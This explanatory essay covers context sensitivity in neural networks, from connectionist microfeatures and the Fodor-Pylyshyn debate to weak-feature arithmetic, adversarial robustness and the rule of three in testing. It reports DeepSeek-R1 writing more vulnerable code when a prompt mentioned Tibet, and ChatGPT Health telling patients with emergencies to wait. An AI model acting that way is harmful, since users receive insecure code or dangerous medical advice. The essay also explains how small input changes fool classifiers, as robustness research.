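# Context sensitivity in neural networks and the limits of laboratory testing

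## What context sensitivity is and where the idea of microfeatures came from

Neural networks, which underlie chatbots, image classifiers and AI coding assistants, are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. A network is context-sensitive if it behaves differently on the same task when the context changes. "Context" means everything in the network's input and surroundings apart from the task itself, such as background details, wording, the user, the available tools and the earlier conversation. Developers test a network in the laboratory before they release it, but they can test it in only some contexts, so context sensitivity limits how far anyone can rely on the results.

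For example, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek, wrote code with security holes 19% of the time when the prompt contained no politically charged words (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*). The testers then gave the model the same base prompt with some background added and compared the code (Uren, 2025, *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*). When they told the model that it was writing for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%, an increase of more than two fifths (The Hacker News, 2025). Because that prompt added both an industry and a place, the two figures alone don't show how much of the rise is due to Tibet. Neither detail is a reason to write worse code, and an industrial control system, if anything, calls for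 more care.

Testing DeepSeek-R1 only on plain prompts would have given a fair estimate for plain prompts but no indication of the other number. The general question is what a tester can infer about a system's behaviour in untested contexts from its behaviour in tested ones.

*Context disaster*, an article on AI alignment (the effort to build AI systems that do what their makers intend), argues that a decision system that caused no trouble in one context can cause a new problem in another without having changed. The article disputes the "safety test objection" to predictions of AI catastrophe. As the philosopher John Danaher formulated it, this common-sense objection is that developers can first test a system in a confined setting and, if they are rigorous, will know that it is friendly before they release it. The article is mostly about the step from weaker AI systems to much smarter ones.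 DeepSeek-R1, an ordinary model doing ordinary programming, is a more modest example of the problem.

### Rules and cues

Explaining why an irrelevant detail would make a difference starts with how a network computes. Smolensky (1988), *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, gives an account that is still useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes connectionism as a movement that "hopes to explain human intellectual abilities using artificial neural networks". A network consists of connected units. Each unit holds a number, its activation, and each connection has a strength, its weight. The influence of unit *i* on unit *j* is the activation of *i* times the weight of the connection from *i* to *j*, so a positive weight pushes *j* up and a negative weight pushes it down. Unit *j* adds up these influences and typically passes the total through a threshold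 or a smooth curve. Most networks arrange their units in layers. The first layer holds the input, such as the words of a prompt turned into numbers, and the last holds the output. The layers in between are called "hidden".

An automatic training procedure, rather than a programmer, normally sets the weights. It repeatedly gives the network sample inputs, compares its outputs with the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly. The samples don't specify what the hidden units should stand for. That is determined during training, and the developers may never find out how. After training, they run the network on a test suite, a fixed collection of inputs with a way of judging the outputs. If the scores are good enough, they deploy the system, which means releasing it to users in the real world.

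An ordinary program responds only to the inputs its instructions use. Suppose a bank's program flags as suspicious any transfer above $10,000 from an account less than a month old. Changing the payee's name, the memo line or the hour of the day doesn't affect the flag, and a tester can know this from reading the program, without running it. If the bank instead trains a network on its past transfers, every field feeds into the network, and any field can pick up some weight. For example, memo lines in capital letters might get a small weight because they were slightly more common among the frauds. That weight won't change the result for most transfers, but it can for one close to the threshold, and several such cues together can have as much effect as one large one.

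Smolensky describes the difference as one between hard rules and soft constraints. A hard rule has consequences whatever other rules exist, but other constraints can always override a soft one, so only the whole set implies anything. New information can therefore cancel a conclusion that the network would have reached without it. Logicians call this kind of inference nonmonotonic.

Smolensky and a colleague built a small network that answered questions about an electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. Given a well-posed problem and unlimited time, the network provably gives the right answer. "It's as though the model had those laws written down inside it," Smolensky writes of Ohm's law and the other circuit laws. The network actually contains a large set of soft constraints that together produce the answers Ohm's law would give under good conditions.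 If it gets inconsistent information or too little time, it satisfies as many constraints as it can and breaks Ohm's law where necessary. Smolensky saw this as a virtue, because a rule-based system tends to fail on bad input while the network still gives a sensible answer. But the example should worry testers, because the network would have scored perfectly on well-posed problems with plenty of time, and a tester could easily have concluded that it obeys Ohm's law.

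### Microfeatures

The word for the small cues, "microfeature", comes from the same period. In 1986 Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted two ways of storing knowledge in a network. The obvious way, a local representation, gives each thing its own unit, such as one for chimpanzees and another for onions. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. An active unit then stands for a microfeature of the item, and the connections stand for "microinferences", which are plausible guesses from one microfeature to another. Any pattern satisfies some of these guesses and violates others. The network settles into a pattern that violates them less than neighbouring patterns do.

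A microfeature is a fine-grained property, below the level of everyday concepts, that a network detects and that provides only weak evidence by itself. It need not match any word in English. Smolensky recounts an experiment that illustrates the idea, although its features were coarser than true microfeatures. Researchers asked people to describe imagined rooms using 40 features, such as having a ceiling, having a window or containing a toilet. They then built a network with one unit per feature and weights computed from the answers. When the units for a ceiling and an oven were turned on, the network also turned on those for a coffee cup and a coffee pot, but not those for a fireplace or a computer. It behaved as if it had the concept of a kitchen, but it had no unit for kitchens or any other kind of room.

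When knowledge is stored this way, learning one fact also changes what the network infers about similar things, which Hinton and colleagues counted among the method's most interesting properties. To teach the network something new, the training procedure changes a great many weights very slightly. If the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, its estimate that gorillas like them automatically rises too, because the patterns for the two animals overlap. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the estimate for gorillas drops again. This effect is called generalization when it helps, but Hinton and colleagues call it interference when it harms a task that requires keeping unrelated facts apart.

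They also ran a simulation in which a network learned to link 20 written words to 20 arbitrary meanings through a middle layer of 20 units. After long training it was right 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle unit typically made several words slightly less reliable, whereas in a network with one unit per word it would have wiped out a single word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced the exact meaning of another word. Such errors are hard to detect from the output alone.

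### Coffee, and the past tense of "go"

Smolensky asked whether a concept, if it is a pattern of small features, has the same pattern in every context. His example came from an opponent, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. In a 1984 debate, Pylyshyn had suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by taking its representation of a cup with coffee and subtracting its representation of a cup without coffee.

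Smolensky carries out the subtraction with six rough features: brown liquid with a flat top surface, brown liquid with curved sides and bottom, brown liquid touching porcelain, hot liquid, upright container with a handle, and burnt odour. He admits that real microfeatures would be finer. Listing the features in that order, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, the cup with coffee is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the empty cup is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The difference is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1), which should represent coffee.

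Subtracting a cup without coffee from a cup with coffee leaves a pattern that represents coffee in a sense, but only coffee in a cup. The curved sides are the shape of the cup, and the porcelain belongs to the cup as much as to the drink. Smolensky also proposes doing the subtraction with a can, a tree and a man, and observes that each leaves a quite different pattern. He does not list the features, but a can may hold dry brown grounds against metal. A coffee tree bears berries, which are neither brown nor hot nor liquid. With the man, the coffee might be a smell on his breath or a stain on his shirt.

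The patterns share a family resemblance, which Smolensky thinks is enough for a network to treat them alike for most purposes, but no single component standing for coffee appears unchanged in all of them. In a traditional program, the symbol COFFEE stays the same and the context consists of the other symbols around it, whereas in a network of the kind he describes, the context changes the makeup of the symbol itself. Testing how such a network handles coffee in cups therefore tests something similar to coffee in cans, without establishing how similar. This was a thought experiment with invented features, so it shows what could happen in a network but not how much of it does.

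The second example is how children learn the past tense of "go". A young child correctly says "went", later starts saying "goed" or "wented", and only later still returns to "went". If the child knew the rule "the past tense of *go* is *went*" from the start, it is puzzling that the child stopped following it. The traditional explanation is that the child has since learned a second rule, "add -ed", which for some reason overrides the first. Smolensky, drawing on Rumelhart and McClelland's network model of the past tense, denies that the child ever had the first rule. The young child knows few verbs, most of them irregular, and the connections that produce "went" are only strong enough to do so within that small vocabulary. As the child learns many regular verbs, strong connections that favour "-ed" form and overpower the old ones. The child then needs much more practice to form new connections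 that cancel the "-ed" when the verb is "go".

Whether children learn this way became a separate dispute, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers under "The Past-Tense Controversy", but its outcome doesn't affect the point about networks. In the coffee example, "context" means what surrounds the coffee in the input, while in the past-tense example it means whatever else the same weights have to store. A network can therefore lose an ability because of further training on something else, and a test result from last month may not hold for this month's version.

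### The objection from Fodor and Pylyshyn

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, also from 1988, argued that thought could not work this way. They pointed out that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorizing a phrase book might know only one of these sentences, but real speakers understand both. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity. The only explanation they see is that both sentences, and both thoughts, consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. This explanation works only if "loves" contributes about the same thing wherever it occurs, so to that extent the parts have to be independent of context.

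They argue that sets of microfeatures do not have parts in this sense. "Has a handle" may help to define a cup, but it is not a part of the concept in the way that "Mary" is a part of "John loves Mary". In their example, a set of active features represents the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally: John as agent, loves, Mary as patient, Bill as agent, hates, Sally as patient. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary yields exactly the same set. One could add a special feature for each combination of person, verb and role, but then the network would need roughly as many features as there are sentences.

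Fodor and Pylyshyn also answer the obvious counterexamples. They say "chicken" has two meanings, animal and food, and context selects the first in "feed the chicken" and the second in "chicken to eat". If context could create the animal meaning, people would also say "feed the pork". They argue that "good" has the same meaning in "a good book" and "a good rest", even though books and rests are good in different ways. In both phrases, it means that the thing satisfies the interest people take in things of that kind.

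Smolensky replies that the argument applies only to networks with one unit per concept. A distributed pattern does have parts. The pattern for a cup with coffee contains a subpattern for coffee and another for the cup, though the boundary between them is blurred. Some features, such as brown liquid touching porcelain, belong to neither subpattern alone, and each subpattern depends partly on the whole. Because the coffee subpatterns overlap heavily from one context to the next, they can play nearly the same role as a symbol that stays identical across contexts.

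That "nearly" matters to a tester. If a system's parts keep their identity across contexts, a check in one context is good evidence about the others, as with the bank's two-field rule, but if the parts merely resemble one another, the evidence weakens as the contexts grow more different. Both sides left room for approximation, since Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves ask only for "approximately the same semantic contribution". For testing, the important disagreement is over how large the differences are, and argument alone could not settle that. Present-day language models easily handle sentences with John and the girl in either order, but this does little to settle it either. Fodor and Pylyshyn always allowed that a network could imitate a symbol-handling machine, so good behaviour on such sentences is compatible with either account of how the network works inside.

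Researchers who study the insides of networks now speak of "features" rather than microfeatures. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) summarizes a view in which a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of vectors, one per feature, and algorithms can find these vectors automatically and in large numbers. This view descends from the 1986 idea, but each feature keeps the same vector in every context, while which features are active and how strongly can vary. Fodor and Pylyshyn might have welcomed that change. The paper also raises a concern related to Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about John, Mary, Bill and Sally. It suggests that networks probably represent more than sets of features, because most computer programs need data structures far more intricate than sets.

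### Wanted and unwanted sensitivity

Context sensitivity is not in itself a defect. Language models are useful largely because they pick up on contextual cues that nobody listed in advance. If someone types "My chest feels tight and my left arm has gone numb" into a clinic's chat service, the model should tell them to call an ambulance. If a novelist wants help with dialogue that contains the same sentence, the model should comment on the dialogue. A model that gave both people the same answer would either be useless to the novelist or put the patient's life at risk.

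Testers are concerned with unwanted context sensitivity, which is not always easy to tell apart from the useful kind. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers presented 60 case descriptions written by clinicians under 16 sets of conditions each, which gave 960 responses. The service recognized textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, but it recommended too little urgency in 52% of all emergency cases. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to seek care within 24 to 48 hours.

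In one condition, a friend or relative played down the patient's symptoms. This shifted the advice towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). For example, if the chance of less urgent advice had been 1 in 11 without the remark, that ratio would raise it to slightly more than half. The patient's race and gender made no significant difference.

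The friend's remark perhaps deserved a little weight. Friends sometimes know that the patient has had the same harmless pain every spring for ten years, and a doctor would take that into account. But a doctor would not let "it's probably nothing" outweigh the signs of a failing lung. The remark was arguably a legitimate cue that got far too much weight, whereas the client's location in the DeepSeek case should have had none. To call either result a failure, a tester needs an acceptance criterion, set beforehand, for what the system should do in that context. The criterion can't come from the network, because the same training that enabled it to distinguish a clinic from a novel also made it give the friend's remark too much weight.

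## The mathematics of many weak features

Simple arithmetic shows how a network that relies on weak cues can do well in one context and badly in another. Suppose a network has to answer a yes-or-no question using 100 microfeatures. Each points to the right answer 60% of the time, independently of the rest, and the network goes with the majority, picking at random if there is a tie. A single microfeature is only a little better than a coin toss, but the majority is right about 98% of the time.

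On average, 60 of the 100 features point the right way. The number varies from case to case with a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if the number drops below 50, which is about two standard deviations below the average and happens roughly 2% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet proved a general version of this in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that if voters judge independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

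Now suppose that in a new context 30 of the features point the right way only 40% of the time, while the other 70 still do so 60% of the time. The average number of correct features is then 70 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.4 = 54. The standard deviation is still 4.9, so the average is less than one standard deviation above the break-even point of 50, and accuracy falls to about 79%. If 50 features change in this way, the average is exactly 50 and the network does no better than chance.

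The bank's fraud detector could run into this problem. Transfers at three in the morning, memo lines in a foreign language and payees in another country might each be weak evidence of fraud. If an honest customer moves to Singapore, all three appear together in ordinary rent payments. The network hasn't changed, and its 98% was correct for customers who stay in their home country.

### Ten thousand weaker features

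Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a similar model with features that can take any value instead of casting a vote. The right answer is a label *y*, either +1 or −1. Each of the *d* weak features follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean *ηy* and variance 1, so it leans towards the label by a small amount *η* (eta), and noise with a standard deviation of 1 mostly hides the lean. The classifier adds up the features and answers +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative.

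With *d* = 10,000 and *η* = 0.02, a single feature has the right sign 50.8% of the time. When the label is +1, the total averages 10,000 × 0.02 = 200. Its standard deviation is only √10,000 = 100, because the noise in different features is independent and largely cancels. The average total is therefore two standard deviations above zero, and the classifier is right 97.7% of the time.

If a new context shifts every feature by 0.04 against the label, the average total falls from 200 to −200, and accuracy drops to 2.3%. Each shift is only 1/25 of that feature's noise, so a tester watching a single feature would have to average about 2,500 examples to detect the shift at twice the standard error.

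If the context shifts every feature by *s* against the label, the classifier's accuracy is Φ(√*d* × (*η* − *s*)), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The factor √*d* multiplies both the helpful lean *η* and the harmful shift *s*, so having many features amplifies a weak disturbance as much as it amplifies weak evidence, provided the disturbance reaches all of them.

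The full model also has one strong feature, which matches the label, say, 95% of the time and is too large for a small shift to alter. A network that used only this feature would be right 95% of the time in either context. To do better, a network has to predict against the strong feature when it is wrong, and only the weak features can show when that is. Suppose a network is right 99% of the time. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases and the network in 1%, so when the strong and weak features disagree, the network must follow the weak ones at least four times in five.

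Then the context shifts the weak features against the label. In the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right, the weak features now contradict it, so these inputs look exactly like the ones on which the network learned to go against the strong feature. The network gets at most a fifth of them right, which limits its accuracy to 19%. By the same reasoning, a network that was right 96% of the time before the shift can be right at most 76% of the time after it. The theorem applies to every classifier, regardless of how many layers it has, because the limit comes from the data.

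Tsipras and colleagues also proved that ordinary training makes a simple linear classifier rely on these weak features. When the features are slightly stronger, the classifier is more than 99% accurate without the shift and less than 1% accurate with it. Training on worst-case shifts produces a classifier that is 95% accurate either way. A second network trained on the same kind of data would use the same weak features and fail under the same shift, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that either will work in a new context.

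The model's conclusion is partly built into its assumptions. Tsipras's team acknowledges assuming that no classifier for this task could be both robust and more than 99% accurate, whereas real tasks may offer enough strong features for both. The shift also comes from an adversary who knows the label and pushes every feature the wrong way. An ordinary change of context isn't chosen to cause errors, and the model doesn't establish how close such a change comes to the worst case.

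Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had already made a similar argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network err. They considered a unit with *n* inputs whose weights have an average size of *m*. Changing every input by a tiny amount *ε*, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the unit's total by *εmn*, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even if *ε* stays the same. They tested this on a simple linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they changed each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, the error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read such images.

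### Summing also protects

The same arithmetic also supports the opposite case, that relying on many weak features can make a system robust. After the loss of any ten of the 100 voting features, the remaining 90 still give the right answer about 97% of the time. A system that depends on one strong cue fails completely when that cue is missing, but a system with a hundred weak ones loses little accuracy when a few are missing. The early connectionists called this graceful degradation and considered it one of the main attractions of neural networks.

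McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton illustrate it in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* with a toy network that links the sight of a rose to its smell. Each smell unit adds up the signals from four sight units, and each signal supplies a quarter of the total. If one sight unit sends no signal, every smell unit still has the right sign, at three quarters of its normal strength. If one sight unit has the wrong sign, the strength falls to half, and if two do, it falls to zero. Reversing a cue reduces the total by twice as much as losing it, because the cue's contribution is then subtracted instead of added. The table applies this to the 100 voters.

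| Change to the 100 features | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 10 deleted | 97% |
| 30 deleted | 96% |
| 30 become coin tosses | 92% |
| 30 change by 20 percentage points, half for the better and half for the worse | 98% |
| 30 get worse by 20 percentage points | 79% |
| 50 get worse by 20 percentage points | 50% |

Present-day language models degrade gracefully too, up to a point. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that switching off as many as 1,000 randomly chosen neurons, the units of the network, made several models only moderately worse at predicting text. But it also reports that altering a handful of critical neurons could cripple a model's language ability. The voting example has no such weak points because it gives every feature equal weight. Damaging neurons also differs from changing the context, which changes the network's input but leaves the network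 intact.

*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives the best defence of using weak cues when the context changes. It argues that networks should use more spurious features, meaning those whose link to the right answer holds in training but may break elsewhere, as long as the features are diverse. Many researchers have instead tried to make networks ignore such features. In the paper's example, two networks learn to recognize camels, cows and dogs, one relying partly on the background and the other partly on the fur. Given a brown dog on grass, the first answers "cow" because cows usually stand on grass, and the second answers "camel" because camels are brown. Their scores for dog, cow and camel are (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.6). Averaging them gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so the combined answer is "dog", which is correct.

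The team tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches added. In training, the colour of every patch matched the digit. In one test, each patch had a 70% chance of losing this link. Two networks that differed only in their random starting weights were right about 71% and 72% of the time, and averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 79%. When the chance was 90%, averaging raised accuracy by only about three percentage points, from 26% or 27% to 29%.

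There is also evidence from ordinary photographs. Lin and colleagues tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, before and after further training on a large photo collection. On five collections of different or harder pictures, the original model averaged 58.1% accuracy and the retrained one 53.8%, while a model with weights halfway between the two reached 63.0%. It correctly identified many pictures that both of the others got wrong.

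These gains are a serious reason not to treat every weak cue as a defect, but they depend on the cues failing in different ways. In the digit experiment, the researchers designed the test so that each patch lost its link separately. When they used only one spurious feature, both networks learned it and averaging helped little. The camel example also needs a third animal, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Two misled networks would then make the same mistake, and averaging couldn't correct it.

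### When disturbances cancel and when they add up

If a context shifts each feature in its own random direction, the total barely changes. In the model with 10,000 features, suppose each shift of 0.04 goes for or against the label at random. The shifts then add up to about 4 in either direction, compared with 400 when they all go the same way, and accuracy stays at 97.7%.

Accuracy still falls when the features only partly agree. If 60% of them shift against the label and 40% towards it, accuracy falls to 88%. With 75% against and 25% towards, it falls to 50%. Among 10,000 independent features, chance would practically never produce even the 60–40 split, so a harmful context needs a cause that acts on many features at once.

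Common causes are easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that jurors who vote in secret, without influencing one another, can still make the same mistakes because they heard the same misleading witness or sat in the same hot room. A new camera can shift all the colours in a picture in the same way, and the move to Singapore changes the hour, the language and the payee together.

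Such dependence also limits accuracy, however many features vote. Suppose the 100 voting features are each right about 62% of the time in nine contexts out of ten but only 40% of the time in the tenth. Each feature is then right about 60% of the time on average. The majority is right about 99% of the time in the nine ordinary contexts but only 2% of the time in the tenth, or about 90% of the time overall. With 10,000 features, the network would be almost always right in the nine contexts and almost always wrong in the tenth, so its overall accuracy would still be about 90%.

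A laboratory that tests only in the ordinary contexts will measure 99%. It will also find that the features are independent, because they are independent within any one context and their dependence appears only when the context varies. Philosophers who study juries face the same difficulty, because votes are independent only when the jurors' shared circumstances are held fixed, and in some circumstances every juror is more likely to be wrong than right.

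A classifier is harder to fool by accident than on purpose. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example with 2,500 inputs in which random noise had to be at least 15 times as large as the worst-case change to alter the answer. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that for a linear classifier with *d* inputs, a change in a random direction typically has to be about √*d* times as large as the worst-case change, or 100 times for 10,000 inputs.

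They also studied an intermediate case, the most damaging change that combines only *m* randomly chosen directions. The factor is then √(*d*/*m*), so if *m* is 1% of *d*, a change ten times the size of the worst case is enough. The result extends to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary, the border between inputs that get different answers, curves only gently. It also gave accurate estimates for the image networks they tried.

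Changes of context plausibly belong in this middle range. Nobody chooses an ordinary context to fool the network, but a few conditions, such as lighting, language or the user's profession, can each change thousands of inputs. Among the many combinations of conditions, some will happen to cause errors. This is a conjecture by analogy, since real conditions are not random directions.

Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for varied contexts, in training as well as in testing. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network in the ordinary way, and it misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial images of handwritten digits. Two versions trained with random noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, while a version trained on adversarial images misclassified only 17.9%.

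### What hidden layers add

So far we have mostly treated the network as a weighted sum. Each feature has a fixed weight, so a given value of the feature adds the same amount to the total whatever else is in the input. A change of context can shift the total by altering the features, or make the features worse evidence for the right answer, but it can't change their weights.

Hidden layers can. A small example is the word "sick", which is a complaint in a hotel review and praise in a skateboarding review. Let *s* be 1 if the word occurs and 0 if not, and let *k* be 1 for skateboarding and 0 for hotels. The network has two hidden units that output zero whenever their total is negative:

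- The first computes max(0, *s* − *k*).
- The second computes max(0, *s* + *k* − 1).

The output is the first minus the second, and a positive output means a complaint. The word "sick" gives an output of +1 in a hotel review and −1 in a skateboarding review. If the word is absent, the output is 0 in both.

No weighted sum of *s* and *k* can do this, because "sick" would have to add the same amount in both kinds of review. People also have this useful ability. McClelland and colleagues reproduce a well-known drawing in which the same ambiguous mark looks like an H in "THE" and an A in "CAT".

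Interactions between details of the context make testing harder. With a weighted sum, a tester can measure how much each detail changes the total, then add up the effects to predict any combination. In the "sick" network, a tester who switched the topic from hotels to skateboarding in reviews without the word "sick" would see no change and might conclude that the topic doesn't matter. Only a test that combines the word with the topic reveals the effect, which is why testers use covering arrays, small sets of tests that include every combination of a few conditions.

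Hidden layers could also make a network more robust. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a deep network, unlike a linear classifier, can represent a function that stays constant around each training example and still tells the examples apart. Training doesn't necessarily find such a function.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that gradient descent, the standard training method, can miss a robust solution in a network with a single hidden layer. Their data form *k* clusters, like breeds of cats and dogs, and the network has to tell the two animals apart. In a robust solution, each hidden unit detects one breed, and its threshold discards faint resemblances to the others. Gradient descent instead makes each hidden unit respond to an average of all the breeds of one animal. The resulting network is accurate on ordinary inputs, but slight changes to an image of a cat,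 away from every cat breed and towards every dog breed, can add up to a wrong answer.

Changes smaller by a factor of roughly √*k*, which is ten for 100 breeds, can fool the averaging network. When the researchers used the breed as the training label, the network learned the separate features and became as robust as the data allowed. The proof assumes that the clusters are at exact right angles to one another and that the starting weights are very small. The researchers also found averaging in experiments on real pictures, where these assumptions may not hold.

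### How well the models fit real networks

A direct test produced evidence against the linear argument. Many modern networks behave like a plain weighted sum of their inputs within a linear region, a set of inputs for which the same hidden units stay switched on. The weights change when a unit switches on or off. Goodfellow's argument requires an image and its adversarial version to lie in the same region, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path between them crosses many regions, significantly more than a path in a random direction. At least for the images tested, the adversarial change therefore altered the weights as well as the total.

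This weakens the linear argument as an account of deep networks. It doesn't affect the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which doesn't assume linearity, but that theorem applies only if the data consist of one fairly good feature and a great many weak ones. Researchers have to look inside trained networks to find out whether they rely on such features.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer another explanation of the same fragility. They attribute it to superposition, in which a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. The features overlap, so changing one disturbs others. In small networks, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that changing robustness changed the amount of superposition. If they are right, features can also change together because of how the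 network represents them, even when nothing in the outside world connects them.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation instead. They studied small pictures of 3,072 numbers each. The pictures that a standard network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat" vary in about 3,060 independent directions, while real photographs of that class vary in roughly 20. Almost any picture is therefore close to one the network would classify as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with fewer such directions were more robust. Salvatore's team also objects that attacks made in many small steps work better than single-step attacks, which is hard to explain if the network is nearly linear. They note that researchers have no consensus on the cause.

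The voting arithmetic doesn't depend on how that dispute ends, but applying it to a particular network takes more information than a tester normally has. To predict a fall from 98% to 79%, the tester would need to know how many features the new context affects, how strongly, and in which direction. The tester can't infer any of this from a high score in the old context.

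## The logic and statistics of testing: what a finite set of tests can show

A tester who can't predict how a network's features will behave in a new context can still treat the network as a black box by supplying inputs, checking the outputs and counting the failures. Two claims about the limits of this method are easy to confuse. The logical claim is that, for any system with more possible inputs than anyone can try, tests can't establish what it does on the untested inputs without an assumption that links them to the tested ones. The practical claim is that the assumptions engineers normally make are less well supported for neural networks than for bridges or pocket calculators.

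Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, illustrates the logical claim with a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in a huge table of unknown origin. The program passes 120 tests, but so would a program whose table was correct for those 120 problems and nonsense everywhere else. The tests can't show which table the program has.

People trust a pocket calculator after far fewer tests. Worden attributes this to engineers having a short theory of how it works that predicts the result for every pair of numbers. A few tests would probably expose the theory if it were wrong, so passing them supports the theory, which also covers the untested inputs. The only available theory of the lookup program is the table itself.

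Worden puts neural networks in the same position as the table, because a full description of a network is a list of billions of weights. When a network passes a test, Worden writes, "it has only passed that test case, and nothing more". This is too strong, because someone who checks randomly chosen entries of the table can estimate what share of it is wrong without any theory of how it works, although the sample can't show that every entry is right. In a trained network, unlike an arbitrary table, similar inputs also share features, so a right answer about chimpanzees makes a right answer about gorillas more likely. How far a test result generalizes depends on which linking assumptions hold.

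### Assumptions that link tested and untested inputs

Engineers conclude that a bridge that holds under 40 tonnes will hold under 39. They assume that nearby inputs produce similar behaviour, which is justified because steel bends only slightly more under a slightly larger load. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this assumption already fails for ordinary software. Programs fail on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than because some measurable stress gets too high. For example, a payroll program can be right on every date except 29 February.

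The assumption that similar inputs produce similar outputs is partly true for neural networks. Their outputs usually change smoothly as the input numbers change, but thousands of tiny changes to those numbers can add up to a different answer. With text, it isn't clear which inputs count as similar. Adding background that barely lengthened the prompt made DeepSeek-R1's code less secure. A proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer would justify the assumption. Sifakis (2026) notes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that researchers can prove this for specified small changes to particular inputs, but that such proofs don't establish the safety of a whole system.

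Testers also assume that one case can represent its class. In the bank's rule-based program, a transfer of $12,000 from a two-week-old account can represent every transfer above $10,000 from a new account, because the program follows the same instructions for all of them. Testers of ordinary software can measure coverage, such as the share of the program's branches that their tests have run.

A network performs much the same arithmetic on every input, so a single test can run nearly all its code and reveal almost nothing. Sifakis argues that tracking which neurons the tests activate doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how that activity relates to the situations that matter for safety. Testers can group inputs by topic, such as "code for heavy industry", but a place name or a polite phrase may change how the network responds to inputs within a group. To justify letting one input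 stand for the group, a tester would need evidence that such details don't affect the results, either from varying them or from examining the network's internals.

Tests of driverless cars often rely on a third assumption, that success in a hard case implies success in an easier one. A car that gets through a crowded junction should manage the same junction with half the traffic. Sifakis reports that AI drivers in simulated scenarios sometimes fail after testers remove vehicles or relax the conditions. One possible reason is that the network used the other vehicles as cues, so removing them changed the context even though a person would find the task easier.

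### The rule of three

Random sampling requires none of the three assumptions about the network, but it does require the tester to draw tests from the same mix of situations that the system will meet in use.

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on an input drawn at random from some mix. The chance that it passes all of *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 3/*n*, this chance is about 5%, and if *p* is larger, the chance is smaller. After *n* tests without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three, and for 3,000 tests without a failure it gives a bound of 0.1%.

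The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, because 5% is one in 20. For 99% confidence, the tester replaces the 3 with the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. "95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. It doesn't mean that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

Nuclear engineers use this calculation. Testers put the computerized shutdown system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, list the conditions that the safety standard IEC 61508 sets for such a claim. Apart from requiring more than 100 tests and no failures, the standard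 requires that:

- the tests have the same distribution as the demands in operation;
- the tests are independent of one another;
- the testers have an adequate way to detect any failure.

A shutdown system meets the last two conditions fairly easily. It normally resets after each shutdown, so one test doesn't affect the next, and the right response to every simulated emergency is to shut the reactor down.

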